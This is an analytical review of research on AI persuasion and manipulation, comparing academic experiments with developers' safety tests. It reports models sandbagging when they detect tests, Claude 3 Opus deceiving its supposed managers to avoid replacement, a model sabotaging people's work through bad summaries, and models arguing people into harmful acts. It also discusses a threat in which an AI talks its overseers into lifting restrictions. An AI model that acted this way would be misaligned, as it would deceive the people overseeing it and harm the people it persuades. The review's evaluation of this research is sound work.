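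Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without instructions to persuade. This had little effect on the decision, because the critical level concerns what someone could achieve by misusing a model. DeepMind said it would keep monitoring the behavior and look for ways to reduce it.

Outside testers sent an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. FAR.AI later found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all requests to persuade people on plainly harmful topics. The tests used different prompts, scoring methods and model versions, which may explain the different results. Neither test measured whether the replies would have persuaded anyone.

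Google DeepMind has published less detail about its later results. By July 2026, its *Frontier safety* page still listed a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) covers manipulation in one row of a table. The model's highest odds ratio for a change of belief, compared with a baseline without AI, was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert threshold.

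But Akbulut and colleagues' highest odds ratios for Gemini 3 Pro were 2.10 on public policy and 4.76 in finance. The same model can therefore score well above or below 3.6 depending on the subject, the participants and the cards. A threshold based on the highest odds ratio would need to keep all three the same, because the effect of changing any of them could be mistaken for a change in the model.

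Google DeepMind's safety reporting had broadened by October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, safeguards and post-launch monitoring as well as tests under the framework. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it also considers whether the model could detect that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. The same problem could affect manipulation trials, since a model that detects a survey experiment might behave differently with real users.

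## How rigorous the academic studies and the developers' tests are

The developers' tests differ from one another about as much as they differ from the academic studies. Google DeepMind's trials use most of the academic method, including paid participants, random assignment, and ratings before and after a conversation. The last two tests in OpenAI's persuasion testing, which ended in 2025, were games that used none of these.

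| Criterion | Academic studies | Developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | Nearly always | Anthropic and Google DeepMind: yes. OpenAI: yes for GPT-4o and for ratings of arguments, no in its two games |
| Random assignment and control group | Usually both, often with a neutral chat or no message | Google DeepMind: random assignment, but the control group read one-sided cards. OpenAI: GPT-4o against human writers and speakers. Anthropic: undisputed facts as a control |
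| Sample size | From a few hundred to 76,977 | Anthropic: 3,832. OpenAI: more than 3,800 in its voice test. Google DeepMind: 10,101 |
| Measured outcome | Mostly beliefs or opinions, sometimes donations or petitions | Google DeepMind: beliefs, petitions and money. Anthropic: opinions. OpenAI: opinions, later ratings and another model's payments |
| Follow-up | Ten days to ten months in several studies | One week in OpenAI's voice test |
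| Preregistration | Usual | OpenAI: thresholds for GPT-4o. Google DeepMind: none mentioned in the main text |
| Public data and prompts | Usual, sometimes without transcripts | Anthropic: data. Google DeepMind: materials, with data planned. OpenAI: mostly summaries |
| Peer review | Journals published many of the studies; the newest are preprints | The companies published the results themselves |
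| Correction of errors | Public corrections to the conspiracy and debate trials | A footnote in Google DeepMind's revised paper |
| Independence | No product to sell, but some government and advocacy ties | Each company tests its own models |
| Model version | Public versions, after release | OpenAI and Google DeepMind: before release, in some tests without safeguards. Anthropic: its public Claude models |

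The stronger academic studies do better than the developers' tests on most of these criteria, especially follow-up and open data. Google DeepMind's nine experiments together had about an eighth as many participants as the British study. Money doesn't explain the gap, because a leading AI company could easily afford a large study. At £12 an hour, the usual pay in the British experiments, a 15-minute session costs £3, so 10,000 sessions cost about £30,000 plus fees.

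The academic studies also vary widely in quality. For example, Moore and colleagues kept only 184 of 413 trials in their second experiment after exclusions, which makes its result much less secure than those of the large political experiments.

Peer review gives the academic studies less of an advantage than it seems to. Reviewers at two leading journals missed the errors in the conspiracy data and the miscalculated p-value in the debate trial. Open data helped more, because outsiders found the problems when they tried to reproduce the conspiracy results. The conspiracy paper came out in September 2024, but its authors didn't tell *Science* about the errors until May 2026, according to Retraction Watch.

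### Saying what the researchers want to hear

Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants adjust their answers to please the researchers. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Mummolo and Peterson, with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. Its size makes it good evidence that knowing the purpose of a survey experiment isn't enough to change the result. But a conversation puts more social pressure on people than a survey question does.

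Two more recent experiments varied what people knew about the chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), warnings cut persuasion by roughly 46%. If people changed their ratings mainly to please the researchers (a demand effect), learning the chatbot's purpose should have made them more compliant. But participants may have taken the warning as a hint that the researchers wanted them to resist, so a demand effect could explain part of the drop.

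A later survey is a better check of whether people really changed their minds, as it was in the 2024 conspiracy trial. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* makes the same argument about its own follow-up, but by then the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Those 1.9 points were probably a real change of mind, since they lasted. The follow-up can't show whether the other 11 points were real changes that faded or answers people didn't quite mean.

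Participants in Google DeepMind's finance and health experiments believed they were testing an investment or health platform, so they were less likely than participants in most academic studies to realize that the researchers were measuring persuasion.

### Ratings and actions

Even an honest rating may be a poor predictor of what someone will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI tried to persuade them to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website and submitted a name and email address.

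The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They therefore changed people's actions as well as their ratings, but the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

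Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that results based on opinions may generalize poorly to behavior. The correlations alone are weak support for this. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so it doesn't rule out a strong relationship. The comparison between strategies is more convincing, because an instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at winning signatures. It added 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies.

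Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. A campaign needs both, but an experiment that measures only opinions will miss the supporters who were persuaded to sign.

This limits what the British study's results on facts, model size and personalization can show, because they all concern opinions. OpenAI's ratings of arguments are even less direct evidence. Participants' impressions of a conversation can be even less reliable. In the contest with expert persuaders, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05).

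### People who leave before the end

Several experiments lost more people from one group than from another, which can undo the balance that random assignment creates. In the first experiment on conspiracy theories about current events, 32 people left the debunking conversation, 3 left the neutral chat and nobody left the group that read a list of facts. In Chen and colleagues' first immigration experiment, the final answer was missing for 2.3% of people with one version of the chatbot, 0.8% with the other and 0.2% in the placebo group. By the follow-up, every group was missing 32% to 36% of answers.

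This matters more when the measured effect is small. Suppose an extra 2% of participants quit when given the chatbot instead of the neutral task, and that they would have ended up 50 points below the group's average. The experiment would then overstate the effect by about 1 point. That error can't explain a 10-point shift in opinion, but it is more than double the British study's estimate for personalization.

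Researchers can test the worst case with Lee bounds. They remove the highest answers from the group that lost fewer people until both groups have lost the same share, then start again and remove the lowest answers instead. This gives a smallest and a largest plausible effect. When Costello, Rabb and colleagues did this for the experiment on current events, the conversation's advantage over the neutral chat mostly held up, but its advantage over the list of facts could have been zero once they allowed for chance. It is therefore less certain that a conversation works better than a list than that it works at all. In the contest with experts, dropout also differed between groups in two of the four experiments, but the AI's lead held up under the same test.

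Voice experiments can lose many more people. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, analyzed 616 of the 870 people who had passed its first attention check, a loss of 29%. It reports no evidence that dropout differed between conditions (p = 0.064), but this is weak reassurance because the result only just missed the usual threshold for significance. The paper also offers technical trouble as an explanation, which is plausible because the study needed working audio.

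### Who takes part

Researchers often use quotas to make their paid samples resemble the population. Dollman notes that the conspiracy trial matched its sample to the US Census on several demographic traits. But quotas can't make participants typical in other ways, such as how willing they are to read several hundred words from a chatbot.

Some participants also have a lot of practice. Many people in the contest with experts took part in several sessions, though the AI also led in their first one. Its lead held in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups the researchers examined, so it is unlikely that one unusual kind of participant produced the result. But those subgroups include only people who agreed to take part.

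Google DeepMind had better geographic coverage than most academic teams, with 2,762 participants in India, while most of the academic evidence comes from the United States and Britain.

### Participants who use AI themselves

A participant can have a chatbot write their side of the conversation, or let an AI agent complete the whole survey. The experiment would then partly measure one model's effect on another. Anthropic found in 2024 that models' judgments were a poor substitute for people's, so such answers could make the measured effect too large or too small.

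Researchers try to keep AI out of their experiments with attention checks, bot checks and chat windows that block pasting. In the first experiment on AI literacy, 312 of 2,361 recruits (13%) failed attention and bot checks. That figure includes careless people as well as bots, and it doesn't count the bots that passed. Participants can also retype a chatbot's answer when pasting is blocked. *Can Humans Detect AI?* examines how people's AI-assisted writing changes when they are warned about a detector, but it isn't a persuasion experiment, so it can't show how much AI use these checks miss.

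The share of AI-written answers in persuasion experiments is therefore unknown. The problem is probably worse in 2026 than in early 2024, because agents have become much better at using a browser. Company tests that recruit people online carry the same risk.

### What developers did with better access

Developers can test models before release and without refusals, and they have usage records, but they have used these advantages unevenly. OpenAI mostly relied on weak measures, testing o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 only on raters or on GPT-4o. Google DeepMind made better use of early access by running a randomized trial of Gemini 3 Pro that informed its decision on safeguards. None of the three companies' persuasion experiments used usage records to measure how often people encounter persuasion in ordinary use.

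Outside researchers have the advantage of being able to test competing companies' models in the same experiment, which none of the developers' published tests did. They are also freer to publish results that make a product look bad. Preregistering a study makes it harder to leave a disappointing result unpublished, and academics have published several, including the weak effects of personalization and of eight weeks with a stealthy chatbot. A developer can stop reporting a test, or report less about it, as Google DeepMind did after Gemini 3 Pro.

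Open data lets outside researchers find mistakes. Akbulut and colleagues found and disclosed the filtering error in their own manipulation study, but nobody outside Google DeepMind can look for other errors until the company releases the data. Among developers, only Anthropic has made its ratings, from 2024, available for anyone to reanalyze.

Academic studies aren't fully open either. The team that ran the contest with experts published its code and the data behind its results, but only 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow the others to be shared, because they often contain personal details and could help someone train a more persuasive model. These are good reasons, but they leave other researchers unable to check how the automatic fact-checker judged the claims in those conversations. The paper's explanation of the AI's success depends on counting those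 claims.

### Independence on both sides

A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, because a high score could delay a release or require expensive safeguards. Academic researchers have no product to sell, but they are not completely independent.

The UK AI Security Institute took part in the British study, the petition experiments and the contest with experts. It paid for the contest, and the British study used a government-funded supercomputer. The institute exists to study the risks of AI, which could influence the questions it asks, and it needs the companies' cooperation to test models before release. Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt, Ben Tappin and Christopher Summerfield worked on all three projects, so a flaw in their chat platform or their way of measuring opinions could affect all three.

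Academics and company staff also write together. In 2025, Summerfield and Hackenburg published an article on AI and democracy with Esin Durmus and Deep Ganguli, who helped write Anthropic's persuasion study. The two groups therefore share some of their ideas about what to test, though this doesn't cast doubt on anyone's data.

Free API credits would create another tie, because a company could influence which models a team can afford to study. The acknowledgments in the three British papers list no such credits. Advocacy groups can also have an interest in the results. The Anti-Defamation League published the experiment by Rabb and colleagues on a page where it also urges readers to press Google and OpenAI to act against AI-generated hate. Randomization protects the trial's result from the influence of that campaign, but an advocacy group has less reason than a journal to publish a disappointing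 result.

### Whether public access is enough

Public access has been enough to measure how far a released model changes opinions. Academics have used it to compare models, instructions and human opponents, and to measure donations and signatures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues reached four companies' models through a single service, OpenRouter, which passes requests to each developer.

Public access has been less useful for explaining the results. The petition experiments used each provider's default settings, so those settings could explain part of any difference between two models. The British team needed open weights to study model size. It could not train GPT-4.5 further because OpenAI didn't offer that option, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*. Researchers with only public access also can't measure how persuasive an unreleased model is, or how often a released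 one persuades people in daily life.

Other teams can also have little time to repeat a test. The version of GPT-4.5 in the British study dates from 27 February 2025. On 14 April, while the researchers were still collecting data, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model (*GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, 2025). It went offline that July, so other teams had less than five months to test the same version. OpenAI's list shows six months' notice for older versions of GPT-5 and o3.

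Public access is therefore enough to study how much a conversation changes people's views, which is the question most academics have asked. Several questions that matter to a company deciding whether to release a model require more than public access.

### How old the results are

It is fair to criticize academic studies for testing outdated models. The delay between a model's release and a study's publication varies widely, and it depends on whether one uses the date of the preprint or the journal article.

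| | Conspiracy trial | British study | Contest with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recent model it tested | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | GPT-4o, version of 27 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 |
| Data collection | January to March 2024 | 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025 | 16 October 2025 to 13 May 2026 |
| Publication | Journal, September 2024 | Preprint, July 2025; journal, December 2025 | Preprint, June 2026 |
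| Delay after the last data | About 6 months | About 2 months; 7 for the journal | About 1 month |
| Delay after the model's release | About 10 months | About 4 months; 8 for the journal | At most 5 months |

Peer review changed the British study's main figures very little. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that the most persuasive combinations moved people who had initially disagreed by 26.5 points, compared with 26.1 in the journal version. The preprint gave readers nearly the same result five months earlier. Some other delays are unavoidable, such as the ten-month wait to measure how much of an effect remains after that time.

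Whether an older result is out of date depends on what it measured. Rankings of models go out of date fastest, because a new release can change the order within weeks. Models' effect on political opinions also seems to have grown since 2024, though the experiments used different issues. The effect of debunking has changed less. GPT-5.2 lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about as much as GPT-4 Turbo had.

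Developers often haven't published their results faster than academics, although they can. Google DeepMind reported its first trial of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month it released the model, but the detailed paper followed at least four months later. OpenAI's most recent published experiment on people's opinions is from 2024 and tested GPT-4o. Academics have since measured how GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 affect people's views.

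## What the academic studies have changed

Academic persuasion studies have clearly influenced other researchers and the people who advise governments, but it is much harder to show that they have changed a law or a company's decision to release a model. This assessment relies on documents in which a company, lawmaker or official adviser cites a result and says what follows from it. Such documents are better evidence of influence than prizes and news coverage, which show that a study is well known but not that anyone acted on it.

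### Citations in developers' work

In Google DeepMind's manipulation study, Akbulut and colleagues review earlier experiments. They cite the British study for its finding that supplying facts matters more than personalization or model size, and the election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland as further evidence that facts persuade. They cite the quiz experiments to show that models can outperform paid human persuaders. They also cite the British study for this, although it had no human persuaders. Their reference list omits the conspiracy trial and the GPT-4 debates, probably the two best-known academic studies in the field.

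The paper lists three gaps in earlier experiments that the new trials were meant to fill: they had mostly tested British and American participants on public policy, had not counted manipulative tactics, and had measured beliefs but not behavior. The academic work may have shaped the design of the new trials, or the researchers may have found the gaps when they wrote up the results. The timing leaves this uncertain, because Google DeepMind had been testing for manipulation since 2024 and reported its first trial of Gemini 3 Pro months before this paper.

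Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to mention manipulation or related ideas in their public documents. This doesn't show that academic results prompted them to do so. OpenAI dropped its persuasion category even though the well-known conspiracy trial had appeared in *Science* seven months earlier.

Anthropic now has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but the test it reports is quite unlike the academic experiments. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on the test, describes a simulated social media platform on which a model has to run a whole campaign, such as one for voter suppression, despite moderators and opponents. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that a version trained to be helpful without the usual safeguards scored in the range associated with the threshold. It also says that the test relies on simulation and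 appears saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top to tell strong models apart. An experiment with human participants would measure whether the campaign's messages change anyone's mind, which this test can't do.

### The EU's rules on manipulation

The conspiracy trial and the British study probably did not shape the EU's ban on AI manipulation that is likely to do significant harm. The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, which dates from 13 June 2024, three months before the trial appeared in *Science* and more than a year before the British study's preprint.

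The academic results would also be hard to use as evidence in a case under Article 5, because a shift of 10 points on a survey scale, or a lost dollar, doesn't establish the kind of harm the Act requires. Akbulut and colleagues used a lower bar for harm in their trials because of ethical limits on experiments. They add that small harms to individuals could amount to a large harm to society.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, covers manipulation more directly. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers who follow the chapter must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Code is voluntary, but WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of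 Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that companies that reject it may face closer scrutiny, because they will have to show compliance in some other way.

The European Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, the same month as the British preprint. The chairs of the safety chapter say in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that they had been working for nine months. So they could have known about the conspiracy trial and the early debates, but that doesn't show that either affected their choice of risks.

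The Code's own influence on companies is easier to trace. OpenAI's 2026 document on meeting its legal requirements, which brought manipulation back, lists the same four risks as the Code. Regulation therefore seems to have led OpenAI to make a change that two years of published experiments had not. The Code's influence on Google DeepMind is less clear, because the company added a manipulation level two months after the Code came out but was already testing for manipulation before then.

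### What official advisers tell governments

Academic studies have most visibly influenced the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks that includes advice on the problems policymakers face. Its section on manipulation cites nearly all the major academic experiments. Six of the seven studies in its main table of results come from outside the AI companies, and the seventh is by Anthropic.

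The review cites the quiz experiments and the GPT-4 debates, among others, for the claim that models are at least as convincing as non-experts, and GPT-3's propaganda articles for the claim that models can match experts in writing. On personalization, it cites two studies that found a benefit, including Matz and colleagues, and three that found little or none. It also includes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with suggestions from a biased model. Their beliefs moved 13 percentage points toward the model's side, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias.

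Several of its figures are at the high end of what the studies found.

| Result | Figure in the review | Figures in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief in the conspiracy trial | 16.5 points | 16.8 in Study 1, 12.3 in Study 2 |
| Effect of GPT-3's propaganda | 21.2 points | 19.1 for all articles; 21.2 without the two that never made the claim |
| Opinion change in the British study | 12 points | 9.4 on average; 11.8 for the best model |
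| Gain from ten times the training compute | 1.8 points | 1.83 for open models; 1.59 with commercial models included |
| Effect of AI in the quiz | 17 points | 12.2 and 15.1 for Claude, depending on the side it argued |

The quiz figure may come from an earlier version of the paper, which the review cites under its old title. None of the differences would overturn the review's main conclusion, that models can change beliefs in experiments but that evidence from real life is limited. A policymaker who reads only the table will still somewhat overestimate the typical effect.

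The same review has also influenced academic research. FAR.AI and its academic partners took one category of topics for their refusal test, undermining human control over AI, from the risks described in the review's 2025 edition.

The UK AI Security Institute helped run several of the largest academic studies, so it can use their findings without citing them, but decisions that followed from the studies are hard to find. In December 2025 the institute and Google DeepMind agreed to do more research together. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists three areas for this research: monitoring models' reasoning, the social and emotional effects of AI, and its effects on the economy. Persuasion is not on the list. The closest topic is "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions correctly but behaves in ways that are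 bad for people's wellbeing.

### What models refuse to argue for

The refusal test clearly grew out of academic work. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, cite the conspiracy trial as a reason to ask whether models would also argue people into believing such theories. Their team includes all three of the trial's authors, and their instructions to the model contain the trial's phrase "very effectively persuade".

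The test exposed a gap in the models' safeguards. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with plainly harmful acts, but when told to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried in 59 of 100 cases. Kowal and colleagues point out that such replies broke the companies' own policies. Fixing the problem therefore meant enforcing existing rules, which a company might have done without outside prompting.

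FAR.AI says in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that it disclosed the results to Google, which quickly started work on the problem for future models. This is good evidence that the study got Google's attention, but not that it led to a lasting fix, because Gemini 3 Pro later complied with almost every harmful request. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro, and much better than Gemini 2.0 Flash. The disclosure could be the reason, but Kowal and colleagues found that compliance had gone up and down with each new release of Gemini Pro, with no overall trend, so Flash's improvement could be the same kind of variation.

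OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models refused more of the plainly harmful requests after the test came out, but FAR.AI doesn't claim in its update that the test caused this, and there is reason to doubt it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had refused nearly all such requests in the first test, so both companies evidently knew how to make models refuse them before the results were published. They may have acted sooner because of the test, but the improvement could also have come from safety training that was already under way.

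### Debunking chatbots in practice

Rabb and colleagues suggest bringing debunking chatbots to the public by building them into search engines and social media, having trusted people recommend them, and buying advertisements that lead to DebunkBot. These are ideas for future research, and they give no figures on use by the Anti-Defamation League, which published their report, or by any other group. The campaign on the report's page calls on technology companies to stop AI-generated hate, not to offer debunking.

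They call engagement the central challenge, and most of DebunkBot's early visitors did leave before the end. They also worry that believers will see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy and suggest being open about its aims and instructions.

Political campaigns have used persuasive chatbots on a larger scale, but it is unknown whether they got the idea from academic research. A campaign that already texts voters has an obvious reason to automate the replies, regardless of the research.

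### Arguments about highly persuasive AI

People who worry about advanced AI are often more concerned about losing control of it than about elections. An AI system that could persuade the people in charge of it might talk them into removing its restrictions or ignoring signs that something was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links persuasion to loss of control in this way, and illustrates the link with an excerpt from the conspiracy trial beside one in which Claude 3 Opus deceives its supposed managers to avoid being replaced. The report describes the debunking as arguably beneficial, but says it also shows that AI can change deeply held beliefs. That somewhat overstates the trial's result, since most participants were not deeply committed to their conspiracy theory.

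The case for concern is strongest when it combines several findings. Models already change people's opinions without being trained specifically to persuade, and training them on whether users were convinced makes them better at it. A developer could do this by accident, because ordinary training on user feedback may reward a model for manipulating people. The review also mentions future agents that could research their targets, send them presents or blackmail them. A dangerous system would need to convince only a few people with the right access, not the public. Kowal and colleagues similarly argue that even a small success rate could do serious harm on a subject like terrorism.

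Skeptics answer that experiments make persuasion look too easy. The review summarizes their case, citing Felix Simon and Sacha Altay on elections and Hugo Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday*. The skeptics argue that outside an experiment, persuaders face rival voices and the cost of reaching people, and people lose more by believing something false. AI companies' investigations of influence operations have found little sign that people shared the content widely, and Meta's figures suggest that AI produced only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media.

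The academic results further support the skeptics. The political effects of persuasion fade, personal information adds little, and eight weeks of covert argument barely changed people's views. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 1.8 points, 10,000 times the compute would add about 7 points on a 100-point scale. That gain would fall far short of letting a model talk almost anyone into almost anything. But the calculation leaves out post-training, which seems to have added several points between two versions of GPT-4o.

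The two sides are partly arguing about different situations. The cost of reaching people matters a great deal to a propagandist, while it hardly matters to an AI system whose supervisors consult it every day. But those supervisors would have colleagues, time to think and a good reason to be suspicious, unlike a study participant paid to discuss the minimum wage for nine minutes. The large academic experiments provide little evidence about how much the system's easy access or these advantages of its supervisors would matter.

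The closest experiment in the review's table comes from Anthropic. In half-hour tasks with documents of 40,000 words, a model that was trying to cause errors raised people's error rate by 40 percentage points. Participants could earn $30, so they had some reason to be careful. But the experiment had only 108 participants and no comparison with a human saboteur. Relying on a bad summary of a long document also differs from being talked out of a safety rule.

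*Cui bono*, a post on an AI safety forum, adapts the refusal test to check whether ChatGPT-4o steers people toward choices that favor AI over safety. The original test relies on explicit instructions, and Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a system that slowly builds trust while hiding its aims would be a different problem.

### Release decisions and shared methods

A developer's test can affect a model's release in a way that no academic study can, because the company can tie the result to a rule, as OpenAI did until 2025 and Google DeepMind still does. But each company released every model for which it published a persuasion result, and the tests informed those decisions without visibly changing any of them.

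Academic studies more often change how other people measure persuasion. For example, Chen and colleagues reused the British study's information prompt, which let them check whether its advantage held for other models. The prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash more persuasive (18.2 people persuaded per 100, compared with 14.8) but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 (19.2, compared with 18.5).

Outside researchers also check what companies conclude from their own data. Google DeepMind reported no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro's more frequent manipulation made it more effective. Kowal and colleagues noticed that on one measure, the odds of changing people's minds had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the error bars covered almost the whole chart. They think the newer model is most likely more persuasive as well as more willing to manipulate. The uncertainty makes that a weak inference,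 but it also weakens the inference that the newer model is no more persuasive. A larger trial could settle the question, and anyone with an API account and enough money to pay participants could run one while Google still offers both models.
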